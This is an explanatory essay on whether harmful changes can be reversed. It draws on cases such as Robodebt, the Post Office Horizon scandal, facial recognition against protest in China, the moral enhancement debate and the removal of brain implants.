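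Michigan took almost two years to stop a system called MiDAS from deciding, with no human review, that people had committed unemployment fraud. The state later re-examined about 22,000 of these decisions and found 93 per cent of them wrong. The unemployment agency failed to notice the mistakes partly because the state had laid off roughly a third of the agency's staff around the time it introduced the software. The layoffs also left fewer people to answer calls from those accused. The state still had enough staff to put people back in charge of fraud decisions in 2015, but some of the accused had already gone bankrupt.

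### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme lasted longer, although many people knew what was wrong with it. A royal commission later questioned ministers, officials and victims, so the case is unusually well documented. The software did simple arithmetic and was not AI in the modern sense, but it replaced human judgement in the way that concerns Kulveit and colleagues.

Australians on benefits report their income every fortnight, and their payments fall as it rises. The tax office records income by the year. When the two records disagreed, officials used to investigate, for instance by asking employers for payslips. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began to automate the comparison, and in 2016 it expanded the scheme nationwide. If people didn't prove what they had earned in each fortnight, the software calculated a debt by spreading their annual income evenly over the year.

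Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 in each of those fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates that the department overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all. She owes nothing, but she has to find old payslips to prove it.

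The department went from investigating about 20,000 cases a year to sending up to 20,000 letters a week. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging of this kind didn't fit the law. Soon after the scheme began, by early 2017, recipients were comparing their debts online, and Colleen Taylor, who worked on compliance in the department, had warned her superiors. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in five cases that such debts had no legal basis. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the department didn't appeal. It accepted the results in those five cases and kept using the same method for everyone else.

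The people who noticed the harm and wanted to end it depended on ministers and senior officials, who were unwilling to act. The government had counted on savings of more than A$1 billion. Legal aid lawyers brought about a change by taking test cases to the Federal Court. The department cancelled the first claimant's debt before a judge could rule on it. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued with her case, and in November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded that her debt was unlawful.

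The Federal Court later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The government repaid the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, then in 2025 agreed to pay A$475 million more. These measures could not fully restore what people had lost. A refund in 2020 could not give back a home lost in 2017, and two mothers told the royal commission about sons who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

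Robodebt was technically easy to stop because it was an extra check on a benefits system that could run well without it. Reversal still took more than three years because the people in charge didn't meet the second condition, wanting to reverse the change. A court could overrule them only because it didn't depend on the department or its software.

### A system the Post Office kept

The British Post Office came to depend on accounting software whose faults had harmed the people who ran its branches. It installed the system, called Horizon and built by Fujitsu, from 1999. The faults made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office required the people running the branches to make up the difference. Courts convicted more than 900 of them, most after prosecutions by the Post Office itself.

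For years the first condition wasn't met, because each branch manager saw only their own accounts. Helpline staff told many of them that nobody else was having problems. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence. The managers began to organise in 2009, after the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven of them. The Post Office defended Horizon for another decade, until a High Court judge ruled in 2019 that it contained errors that could cause shortfalls. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in a single act.

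By then the Post Office wanted to replace Horizon and nobody was stopping it, but the third condition wasn't met, because branches used the system for almost every transaction and couldn't switch it off until a replacement was ready. The replacement project ran years late and far over budget. In 2025, more than five years after the ruling, branches were still using Horizon and the Post Office was still extending its contract with Fujitsu. The judge had found the version in use by 2019 much more reliable than earlier ones, so the Post Office hadn't kept all the old faults.

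Neither scandal shows that such dependence is irreversible. With enough money and time, the Post Office can replace Horizon, since other companies can build accounting software. Both scandals ended because people could complain to reporters, sue and campaign without much fear of arrest.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Kulveit and colleagues predict that AI will help states prevent this sort of opposition. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested part of that prediction in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They matched records of almost three million government purchases with 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports. After unrest in an area, the local authorities bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras to go with it.

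It is harder to tell whether the technology reduced protest. Officials buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might show more unrest in the areas with the most cameras even if the cameras worked. The four economists therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which officials can't control. Weather that favoured protest was followed by more unrest in areas that had bought little facial recognition, but it made less difference in areas that had bought a lot.

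The study also found that companies that won these government contracts produced about 49 per cent more software products over the next two years, including products for commercial customers. Unrest led officials to buy the technology, which gave companies money to improve it, and the improvements could make the next protest easier to prevent. This is the kind of self-reinforcement that Arthur's model describes, though the study doesn't show how long it would continue.

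The economists say they can't directly estimate how much facial recognition reduces unrest, and areas that buy a lot of it may also hire more police or censor more news. Censorship would hide protests from the study's database, which is built on news reports. The results also cover only a few years. In November 2022, after that period, people protested in many Chinese cities against the government's strict pandemic controls. Police used phone data and facial recognition to track down some of the protesters, but the government dropped most of the controls within weeks. Other pressures, including the spread of the virus, probably contributed.

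For the protesters, the technology mainly affected the fourth condition. They noticed a harm and wanted to change it, but the state could identify and punish them. Protest was still possible, and human officers still had to make the arrests. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can make objecting riskier, but weak evidence that it can make a policy permanent.

### Whether anyone can still do the work

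The gradual argument depends most on the third condition, the ability to go back. Businesses that recently reversed course have mostly done so while the skills were still available. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI voice system. Its staff union objected that calls were increasing and that managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank admitted its mistake, apologised and offered the workers their jobs back. In 2024 the payments company Klarna said its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company began to recruit people again.

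In both cases the company noticed the problem within a year or two, and many people know how to do customer service. It would be much harder to rehire specialists who had retired, or to find replacements if nobody had trained any.

The United States Navy is an older example of an institution that recovered a skill it had let go. The Naval Academy cut back its teaching of navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015 because an enemy might disrupt the satellites. The skill had survived elsewhere, including at the Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching it because its students had to pass an exam in it to get their licences.

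An institution's ability to reverse its adoption of AI may depend on what other institutions have done. Suppose 20 courts each employ five clerks who can draft judgments, and one court replaces its clerks with software. If it later changes its mind, it can recruit from the 95 clerks who still work for the other courts. But if all 20 courts replace their clerks and change their minds only after the clerks have retired, none of them can recruit any, even though each made the same decision as the first court. Successful reversals by individual courts would be weak evidence that all of them could reverse together.

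### Dependence that nobody reports

All these cases became public because somebody discovered a failure, so they are a poor guide to how common dependence is. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) tries to widen the sample. It examines abandoned systems in a repository of AI incidents and controversies to which the public contributes reports. Most of those systems had already reached the public, so the study also surveys people who work on AI about projects that organisations dropped before release.

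Such a survey can find more systems that organisations gave up. It is much less likely to find systems that an organisation would give up if it could, or whose faults nobody there can recognise any more, because these cases produce no scandal or cancelled contract. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people retain over decisions, but acknowledge that researchers often lack an outside reference point. An agency could get some idea of its dependence by switching its software off for a week and seeing which work stopped, though it has little reason to try while everything appears to be going well.

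## Arguments about altered minds and the capacity to dissent

A change to a person's mind is harder to check than an agency's dependence on its software. People may say they are glad they changed, but the intervention may have altered the values they use to judge the change or left them unable to imagine the alternatives.

People's approval of a change they have undergone is evidence that it was good only if people approve more often after good changes than after bad ones. Suppose a treatment has a 50 per cent chance of doing more good than harm. With a hearing aid, perhaps 90 per cent of users approve if it does them good and 20 per cent if it doesn't. One user's approval then raises the chance that it did good from 50 to 82 per cent. With a drug that also makes people contented, perhaps 95 per cent approve if it was good for them and 90 per cent if it was bad. Approval then raises the chance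 only to 51 per cent. A complaint would be more informative, raising the chance that the drug did harm from 50 to 67 per cent, but few users would complain.

### Three ways to stop objecting

Suppose a woman has campaigned for years against her town's night curfew, and then stops. She may have had a stroke that left her unable to follow the argument, and so unable to object. She may have started taking a drug that makes her content with most things, so that she could still explain what is wrong with the curfew but no longer wants to. Or she may have seen figures showing that assaults fell by half after the curfew began, and decided that she had been wrong.

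Only the figures gave her a reason. If she found out the police had invented them, she would start campaigning again, whereas the drug would have made her just as content with a curfew that doubled the number of assaults. One test of persuasion is therefore whether the person would think differently if the facts were different. The answer isn't always clear, because moods affect which reasons people take seriously. A man recovering from depression may accept arguments for going back to work that he dismissed a month earlier, and both the arguments and the treatment helped change his mind.

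In terms of the four conditions for reversal, a person who can't follow the argument may not notice a harm, and a person who is content won't want to undo it.

### The case for moral enhancement

Philosophers have discussed such changes at length in the debate over moral enhancement, which here means using drugs, genetic changes or brain stimulation to make people morally better. The best-known advocates of moral enhancement, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) that people now have the means to wipe out life on Earth, and that moral education alone probably won't stop them from doing so.

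Persson and Savulescu think it is easier to harm people than to help them, and that scientific progress is giving more people the means of mass killing. Suppose one person in ten million would use a weapon that could kill millions. If a thousand people know how to make it, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about 1 in 10,000. If ten million people know how, the chance is 63 per cent. Cognitive enhancement would speed up the science, so Persson and Savulescu want moral enhancement to come first or at the same time. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they suggest it could include giving men in general as much capacity for sympathy as women in general have.

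The philosopher John Harris disputes the claim about harm in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). Persson and Savulescu had pointed to the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, and said that people can almost never save that many lives so quickly. Harris replies that an airline passenger, Jasper Schuringa, probably did so in 2009 when he tackled a man who was trying to blow up a plane carrying 290 people. But Schuringa could save them only because somebody was about to kill them, and when there are many possible attackers, defenders have to succeed every time.

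Harris also objects that while cognitive enhancement is delayed, people will go on dying of diseases that cleverer researchers might have cured. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that the delay would hold back moral enhancement too, because developing it requires the kind of scientific advance that cognitive enhancement could bring. They propose first enhancing the cognition of researchers working on moral enhancement. Once those researchers succeeded, other people could have cognitive enhancement if they accepted moral enhancement first.

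That condition could make a mistake in the moral enhancement very hard to correct. After a generation, nearly everyone with an enhanced ability to spot the flaw would also have had the moral enhancement, which might stop them from minding it. In an earlier paper, which Harris quotes, Persson and Savulescu went further and argued that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. If everyone had it, there would be no untreated people to compare them with.

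### The God Machine

Harris's main objection is that people can't choose to do good unless they are also free to do wrong. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris also argues that there is no virtue in doing what one has to do.

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012), Savulescu and Persson explore this question by imagining a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, rape or torture, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea without noticing. It doesn't interfere with lesser wrongs such as petty theft or tax evasion.

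Persson and Savulescu argue that this would leave people with extensive freedom. If a woman decides to stay in a room, unaware that somebody has locked the door, they say she stays freely because the lock had no effect on her decision. Similarly, a person who never comes close to murder makes all her decisions for her own reasons, and the machine never has to act. They take this argument from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Would-be murderers do lose a freedom, but Persson and Savulescu think sparing the victims matters far more. David DeGrazia's review of the debate, *The Ethical Desirability of Moral Bioenhancement*, also warns against exaggerating the value of freedom, while another writer, Bronstein, doubts that the trade is worth making.

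Robert Sparrow's reply, *Better Living Through Chemistry*, uses Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination. On this account, people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only while the master allows it. Sparrow concludes that the God Machine could make people unfree even if it acted only when they chose wrongly. He also thinks any real technology for shaping people's behaviour is much more likely to do harm than good.

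Harris asked how anyone would regulate or challenge such a machine, and Persson and Savulescu answered that an elected assembly could review it regularly. This partly meets Sparrow's objection, since people are less at the mercy of a power they control. But Persson and Savulescu would keep permanent lists of allowed and forbidden acts, with the forbidden list including killing and torturing innocent people who don't consent. If members of the assembly were about to decide to take an act off either list, the machine would prevent them from making that decision. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit on democracy by pointing out that voters helped bring Hitler to power.

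Nobody could then correct a mistake in the permanent lists, even if the mistake was only in a definition. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed that doctors treat patients as dead once their brains had permanently stopped working. This made it easier for surgeons to take organs from donors whose hearts were still beating. If engineers had built a God Machine in 1950 and defined killing as stopping a beating heart, it would have prevented these operations. Legislators who set out to revise the definition would have changed their minds before the vote, believing they had good reasons. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* raises a similar difficulty about praise, since people who refrain from a terrible crime could not know whether they deserve any credit.

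In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris asks whether something can be a moral enhancement if it stops people from choosing to try to be good. Persson and Savulescu agree that the God Machine isn't one, because it doesn't improve anyone's motives. In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Jonathan Pugh points out that someone who has lost only the freedom to act may keep the same immoral motives. This makes the God Machine easier to reverse than a treatment that changes motives, because people would still have much the same desires after it was switched off. However, the machine might also prevent people from switching it off.

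### Enhancement compared with upbringing

Persson and Savulescu reply to the charge that moral enhancement bypasses reasoning. They say that sympathy is itself a response to reasons, such as another person's suffering. G. Owen Schaefer distinguishes direct moral enhancement, which aims to give people particular beliefs or motives, from indirect enhancement, which helps them reach good conclusions of their own. He worries that a state programme of direct enhancement would suppress dissent, and that moral progress would become almost impossible without anyone to challenge conventional wisdom.

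In *Moral Neuroenhancement* (2017), Brian Earp, Thomas Douglas and Savulescu reply that moral education also gives children particular values, often before anyone explains the reasons. They think voluntary enhancement would largely meet Schaefer's concern. But children in the same town learn from parents and teachers who disagree with one another, and the children argue about what they have learnt. A programme that gave everyone the same motives would remove those disagreements, so Schaefer's concern is more serious for such a programme than for one in which families make different choices.

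The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) that choosing a child's genes differs from educating the child, even when only one family is involved. Suppose a girl's parents want her to be a musician. If they raise her to be one, they have to give her reasons or at least encouragement, and at fifteen she can tell them that music was their ambition and give it up. If they choose genes for musical talent before she is born, she can still argue with them later, but they decided before she could answer and she can't undo it. Habermas thought she might find it hard to see herself as the sole author of her life, or as her parents' equal. He accepted genetic changes that prevent serious disease, because parents can reasonably assume the child would agree to them.

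The usual answer is that nobody chooses their genes. A girl who inherits the same musical talent by chance can't contest it either, and nobody thinks this makes her unfree. Schooling also shapes children before they can object, and an adult can't go back and grow up speaking a different first language. Habermas replied that a natural inheritance involves no intentions, so this girl isn't living out someone else's plan. That explains why a designed child might feel resentful, but the designed child has the same abilities as the other girl and can give up music just as easily.

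His argument is stronger when parents design the traits a child would use to disagree with them. A girl designed to have perfect pitch can quit the violin, but a girl designed to be obedient might never think of quitting. Nobody can reliably design such a temperament today, and the clinical evidence on heritable changes concerns much simpler traits.

### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect an irrational preference for the status quo. Suppose someone opposes raising everyone's memory by a tenth because people would brood over old quarrels. By that reasoning, lowering it by a tenth might be good, because people would forgive each other sooner. If she thinks that would be bad too, she should explain why the present level is the best possible. If she can't, she may favor it simply because it is the status quo.

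The test doesn't show that increasing people's memory would be good, and sometimes there is a convincing explanation for why a moderate level of a trait is best. Earp, Douglas and Savulescu note that grief counsellors who can't distance themselves from their clients' pain may become exhausted and do their job less well. People with too little empathy ignore suffering, so a moderate amount could well be best. Earp and his colleagues suggest that helping people control when they feel empathy would be more useful than giving them more of it.

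An opponent of improving memory could object that the change is irreversible and nobody yet knows whether it is good. People might find out by waiting, but it would then be too late for those who had already changed. The objection depends on this uncertainty, because people who had a better memory and were right to want to keep it would lose nothing by being unable to give it up. It passes the test because it counts equally against an irreversible reduction in memory. But waiting also has irreversible effects, including the deaths that concern Harris.

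Transition costs can also explain why a change in either direction would be bad. Suppose a better memory is worth 1 unit a year, but adjusting to any change in memory means a one-time loss of 12 units, as people revise their habits and schools rewrite their courses. Someone with ten years to live would lose a net 2 units from the enhancement, and would lose 22 if their memory were reduced by the same amount. They would be right to refuse both changes, even though the higher level is better. Someone with 40 years to live would gain a net 28 units from the enhancement, and a newborn baby would have no habits to revise. Transition costs can therefore give some people a good reason to stay as they are, but they are a weak reason for keeping humanity at its present level forever.

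Bostrom and Ord added a second test that accounts for these drawbacks. They imagine that a chemical gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage, so everyone gets a permanent treatment that raises their intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later, the chemical is about to disappear, which will make people more intelligent than they ever were. Hardly anyone would put more poison in the water to prevent this. Yet society would have to adjust just as it would after an ordinary enhancement, so anyone who would let intelligence rise apparently thinks the gain is worth the adjustment. However, people might refuse to poison the water because they think it is wrong to damage anyone's brain, whatever level of intelligence is best.

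The tests are less useful for traits that affect a person's standards. Most people can judge fairly well whether they would want a better memory. But if a drug made them more deferential, they might be glad to stay that way simply because the people they deferred to approved.

### Judging a change before and after it

The philosopher L. A. Paul has shown why relying on what people think before a change, rather than on their approval afterward, is also difficult. She calls an experience transformative if people can't know what it is like until they have it and it also changes what they care about. Having a child is one of her main examples. A woman who has no children can't accurately imagine being a mother, and even if she could, she might judge it by preferences that motherhood would change.

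Tubig and Klein, in *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience* (2024), suggest that some brain stimulation could be like this. They are interviewing people at risk of dementia who have each had a parent, sibling or child with the condition. The interviewees watch short videos about imaginary brain devices, some of which improve memory or the ability to find words. Most can discuss the ethics of such devices in general, but some have found it hard to imagine having an enhancement themselves.

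Tubig and Klein first took this for a weakness in their method, but then began to think the difficulty might lie in enhancement itself. The finding is early, and clearer videos might still solve the problem. The interviewees have also watched someone lose mental abilities, which isn't the same as gaining new ones. But if Tubig and Klein are right, people who refuse an enhancement know as little about it as people who agree to one.

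Someone who has tried the enhancement and then reversed it might be a better judge. A student who takes a stimulant for a month and then stops can compare two recent states of mind, and may notice while off the drug that she had been neglecting her friends. Temporary trials are therefore useful evidence, provided that people return to their unenhanced state afterward.

In *Neuroethics beyond Normal*, John Shook and James Giordano argue that reversibility is "the core problem, not the easy answer", because people with augmented abilities may refuse to give them up or to return to a society that makes no allowance for them. An observer couldn't easily tell whether such a person was protecting something valuable or whether the enhancement had produced the refusal. Removing the enhancement by force would alter the person's mind against their will, which is one of the things critics of enhancement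 want to prevent.

This problem could arise for soldiers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* notes that soldiers return their weapons when they leave the forces, and asks what should happen to an enhanced brain or a robotic limb. If the army still had authority over the enhancement, it could require veterans to have it removed, at some risk to their health.

Biomedical changes may also be easier to undo than the effects of education. Shaw (2018), in *Counterproductive Criminal Rehabilitation*, suggests that if a biomedical treatment made an offender more dangerous, doctors might be able to reverse it biomedically. A skill learnt in a classroom is much harder to take away. Most people who can read could not deliberately forget how, whereas a short-acting drug usually clears from the body within days of the last dose.

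Biomedical changes may be easier to reverse than education, but people may be less likely to want to reverse them. Education is hard to undo, but people can use what they learned to reject it. Someone who learns to read at a strict religious school can later read books by the school's critics. A drug may be easy to stop taking, but it may also leave its user uninterested in questioning its effects. How hard it is to remove devices is a separate question, covered in the clinical cases.

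### How competition makes enhancement compulsory

People may use an enhancement that they would prefer nobody to have. Suppose 100 people of equal ability apply for ten jobs, and each job is worth 100 units to whoever gets it. A drug improves performance in the interview, but its side effects leave each user 3 units worse off. Without the drug, each applicant has a 10 per cent chance of getting a job. Being the only one to take it raises an applicant's chance to 20 per cent, and being the only one not to take it lowers it to 5 per cent.

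| | None of the others takes the drug | All the others take the drug |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant who doesn't take it | 10 | 5 |
| An applicant who takes it | 17 | 7 |

Each applicant does better by taking the drug, whatever the others do. But if they all take it, they end up with 7 units each rather than 10, and the same number of people get jobs. No law requires anyone to take the drug, but refusing it halves a person's chance of getting a job.

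This is harder to reverse than a coordination trap. Once all Swedish drivers were on the right, nobody wanted to be the first to go back. But if all the applicants agreed to stop taking the drug on the same day, each of them would gain 7 units by breaking the agreement. Somebody would have to test them and punish cheats, as anti-doping agencies do in sport. There is no such agency for office workers, and a country that gave up enhancing its soldiers would have to trust its rivals to do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns of an arms race for this reason.

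Competition doesn't make an enhancement bad. If the drug also helped people do their jobs better, and the better work was worth 5 units to each applicant, they would all end up with 12 rather than 10. But someone with other reasons to refuse would be under just as much pressure to take it.

Soldiers are under more pressure than most people to take drugs they are offered, because refusing can harm their careers, and comrades in elite units may see refusal as a lack of commitment. The US Air Force gave pilots the stimulant dextroamphetamine for long missions and called its use voluntary. But under the consent form, a commander could declare a pilot who refused the drug unfit to fly a particular mission.

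This kind of pressure can also affect who is left to object. If people who refuse an enhancement rarely get senior jobs, those who write the rules about it will mostly have accepted it, and many of them will sincerely believe it did them good.

### Populations designed to approve

MacAskill's Forethought essay describes an extreme version of this. He expects that after AGI most new beings will be AI systems whose designers can choose their preferences, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's too. He thinks the citizens of a future dictatorship are more likely to support it, because their designers made them that way, than to secretly hate it, as people often imagine many would. A dictator who could be certain that they would never rebel wouldn't need to watch or censor them.

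The revolutions of 1989 depended on hidden dissent that events brought out, but a population designed in this way would have none. A fair election or an anonymous survey would show genuine support for the government, but that support would not be evidence that the government was good.

Designing people's values could have a similar effect in a free society. The physicist Max Planck held that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with different ideas replace them, and MacAskill suggests that moral progress may work the same way. If so, parents who designed their children to share their moral beliefs could stop that progress, even if every family acted freely and out of love. Families would still disagree with one another, but each might pass on its moral mistakes for as long as it had descendants.

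People might also make their own beliefs permanent. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who chooses to be absolutely certain that his religion is true. By probability theory, someone who is 99.9 per cent sure of a claim should become only about 50 per cent sure after seeing evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if the claim is false, but someone who is 100 per cent sure should stay that way whatever they see. MacAskill expects that ordinary people might feel social pressure to make themselves permanently incapable of holding views that their community finds abhorrent, such as racist or communist ones. Many would see this as a way to prove their sincerity.

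These scenarios require much more precise control over minds than anyone has. If the design failed in one person in a thousand, a population of a hundred million would contain 100,000 possible dissenters. A government that knew about such failures would have a reason to keep watching people. The designed citizens would also have to stay loyal as they learnt and grew older, and an institution run by AI would face the same problem of drift. MacAskill's argument shows what would follow from reliable design, but not that such design is possible. It is stronger for AI systems than for human children, because engineers can copy an AI that has passed their tests.

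### Whether better reasoning would protect dissent

Enhancement might also make people better at dissenting. Harris prefers general cognitive enhancement and education to moral enhancement partly because prejudices often rest on false beliefs, which better reasoning can expose. Shaw describes growing support for this approach. Schaefer and Savulescu want to improve people's memory, factual knowledge and logic to help them make moral judgements without telling them what to conclude. Norbert Paulo and Christoph Bublitz argue that such improvements could give citizens the abilities that democracy requires.

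In the curfew example, a better reasoner would notice sooner that the police had invented their figures, and would explain this better to her neighbours. This enhancement helps people meet the first condition for reversal, noticing the harm, and need not weaken the others.

But better reasoning also helps people who want to prevent dissent. Shaw points out that an offender could use the same abilities to think more carefully about right and wrong or to plan a crime and avoid arrest. Likewise, secret police with better memories would be better at finding dissidents. If only officials had the enhancement, opponents could be worse off than if nobody had it.

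Reasoning may not correct beliefs that people are determined to keep. In an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, Americans interpreted figures on whether a gun ban had reduced crime. Those who were good with numbers were more divided along political lines than those who weren't, apparently because they used their skill mainly when the obvious reading didn't suit them. Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results.

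The effect of cognitive enhancement may depend on whether it comes before or after a person makes himself absolutely certain of his beliefs. Someone who becomes a better reasoner while still open to evidence can see what is wrong with an offer of absolute certainty and turn it down. A zealot who enhances his reasoning after making himself certain will be better at finding arguments for what he already believes.

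## Clinical cases of brain devices and heritable changes

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places thin electrodes deep in the brain and connects them to a battery-powered pulse generator, usually under the skin of the chest. The current changes the activity of nearby brain cells. Many people with Parkinson's disease have this treatment to help them control their movements, and researchers are trying it for depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and anorexia. Doctors often call it reversible because they can switch off the current or remove the electrodes. The older alternative, lesioning surgery, permanently destroys a small area of brain tissue.

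### Whether deep brain stimulation is reversible

Devan Stahl and colleagues dispute this description and argue that psychiatric brain stimulation needs the same legal safeguards as other psychiatric brain surgery. In *No going back?*, Pugh (2019) accepts much of their evidence but points out that "reversible" has two senses. An effect is reversible *simpliciter* if it is not permanent, like a cold, which goes away even though the patient can't choose when. It is reversible in what Pugh calls the full-blooded sense only if the patient also has some control over whether and when it is reversed.

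Several findings suggest that the treatment as a whole is not reversible in either sense. Post-mortem studies have found slight damage and scarring around the electrodes. Some people with movement disorders kept the benefits of stimulation after doctors switched it off, perhaps because more than four and a half years of stimulation had reorganised their brains. An earlier study found no such lasting benefit after six months. Two people who had stimulation for chronic pain developed epilepsy. Little is known about the effects over much longer periods.

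Pugh replies that the scarring doesn't appear to have harmed people with movement disorders, and that patients have years to stop treatment before their brains reorganise. This is reassuring when the lasting effect is a benefit. If a side effect could become permanent in the same way, patients would have to notice it and decide to stop treatment before it did.

Other effects clearly depend on the current. Pugh describes a man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulation let him move but made him manic and unable to make his own decisions. With the current off, he was lucid but so disabled that he would have to live in a nursing home. His doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric ward. He had experienced both states before he decided, which is impossible for someone considering a lesion.

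Pugh concludes that this kind of control is an advantage over destructive surgery, mainly because patients can keep making decisions about their treatment. That advantage doesn't prove that stimulation is the better choice. A successful lesion gives a permanent benefit with no battery to replace, and when Pugh wrote, no published study had compared the two treatments for psychiatric disorders.

How much of the effect of deep brain stimulation remains after the current stops may depend on where the electrodes are. Casquero-Veiga, Bueno-Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Exploratory study of the long-term footprint of deep brain stimulation*, put electrodes into 25 obese rats, targeting either the lateral hypothalamus, which helps control appetite, or the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Twelve rats received an hour of stimulation a day for 15 days, and the rest received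 none. The researchers scanned the rats' brains one day after the stimulation ended and again a month later.

In rats with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, brain metabolism changed in much the same way over that month with or without stimulation, so the electrodes themselves were probably responsible. In rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, metabolism changed widely without stimulation and very little with it, which the researchers interpret as a lasting effect of the stimulation. However, some markers of the connections between brain cells differed after stimulation at either site, so the nucleus accumbens rats hadn't entirely returned to normal either. One of the four groups had only four rats, and the researchers call the study exploratory.

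Surgeons can also remove implanted electrodes. *Removing and reimplanting deep brain stimulation therapy devices in resistant OCD* (Real, Plans and colleagues, 2016) describes a young man whose first electrodes lowered his score on a 40-point scale of obsessive-compulsive symptoms only from 38 to 35. Surgeons removed the electrodes after 18 months, and his symptoms returned to their earlier level. A month later they implanted new ones in a different place, and his score eventually fell to 22. Real and colleagues present the case as evidence that the treatment is reversible, but the first electrodes had produced very little improvement to reverse.

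### An implant that only gave warnings

An implant can change people without stimulating the brain. In the first human trial of a device that warns of seizures, surgeons in Australia gave 15 people with severe epilepsy an implant that recorded activity from the surface of the brain. It learnt the patterns that came before each person's seizures and sent warnings to a hand-held display, so that the person could take medication or go somewhere safe. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the participants about how the device had affected them.

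Four of the six patients felt more confident or more in control. One of them could do things such as play cricket, and another, Patient 6, said she could bake and shower safely. Patient 4 ignored the warnings and carried on as before.

Patient 3 had coped with epilepsy by pretending she didn't have it, and a display that was "always beeping and always red" made this impossible. She had previously felt strange only during seizures, but now she felt different from other people all the time. She felt she had no control over what she would do, and became depressed, as she had been before the trial.

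Patient 6 said of the device that "it became me". She also said that nothing could stop her, which Gilbert and colleagues treat as a possible sign that she had a distorted view of her abilities. They acknowledge that they couldn't check anyone's account against the facts. Six interviews can show that both reactions occur, but not how common either is.

Since the device put no current into the brain, these changes must have come from the warnings and how people responded to them. Switching the device off would stop the warnings immediately, but Patient 3 would still know what she had learned from them about her illness, and Patient 6 would remember being able to bake without fear.

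### Losing a device

One participant in the epilepsy trial, Rita Leggett, had to give up a device she wanted to keep. Her story appears in the magazine article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, and academic papers call her Patient R. The trial ended for financial reasons, and there was no money for the continued care and technical updates she would have needed. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) recounts that she considered taking out a second mortgage to keep the device. She eventually agreed to the removal, and described switching the device off as the start of a period of mourning.

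*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), a paper about her case, says that the removal "robbed" her of new abilities. She consented to it, but the alternative was keeping an implant that nobody would maintain. Her case also shows that control over a device has to include being able to resume using it as well as stop. She could stop whenever she liked, but she couldn't start again once the device was removed. She no longer received its warnings, but she still grieved and remembered what she had been able to do with it.

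Hansson (2021), in *The ethics of explantation*, describes a similar loss among blind people in the Dobelle project, which ran from about 1975 to 2005. Surgeons placed electrodes on the visual cortex, and some participants learnt to navigate by the points of light these produced. They lost that ability when the device failed or the study ended, and some had paid as much as $200,000 to take part. Hansson proposes that an implant that does the work of an organ should count as part of the patient's body while it is implanted, so that the patient has an inalienable right to it. He also thinks a patient's inability to pay for continued use is not an acceptable reason to remove an implant.

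A right to keep an implant does little for a user if the maker stops supporting it. More than 350 people received the Argus II, an eye implant that gives some blind people a crude form of sight. According to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*, the implant's maker, Second Sight, began phasing it out in 2019 and then came close to financial collapse, leaving users without the support and upgrades they had been promised. Science Friday reports that one user, Barbara Campbell, was changing trains in a New York subway station when she heard a few beeps and her implant shut down, four years after she had begun using it. Users of an abandoned device can't count on a repair when it fails, so they may be left with the implant and none of its benefits.

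### How often anyone plans for removal

Doctors call the surgical removal of an implant "explantation". The review by Vooijs and colleagues covers 100 publications about devices in the brain or spinal cord, and only three of them define the term. In 44, "explantation" could include replacing a battery or putting in a new device. Medical complications, most often infection, appear as a reason for removal in 83 publications, while only six mention changes in thinking or behaviour. Most of the publications are medical, so these figures may reflect what surgeons record rather than what matters to patients.

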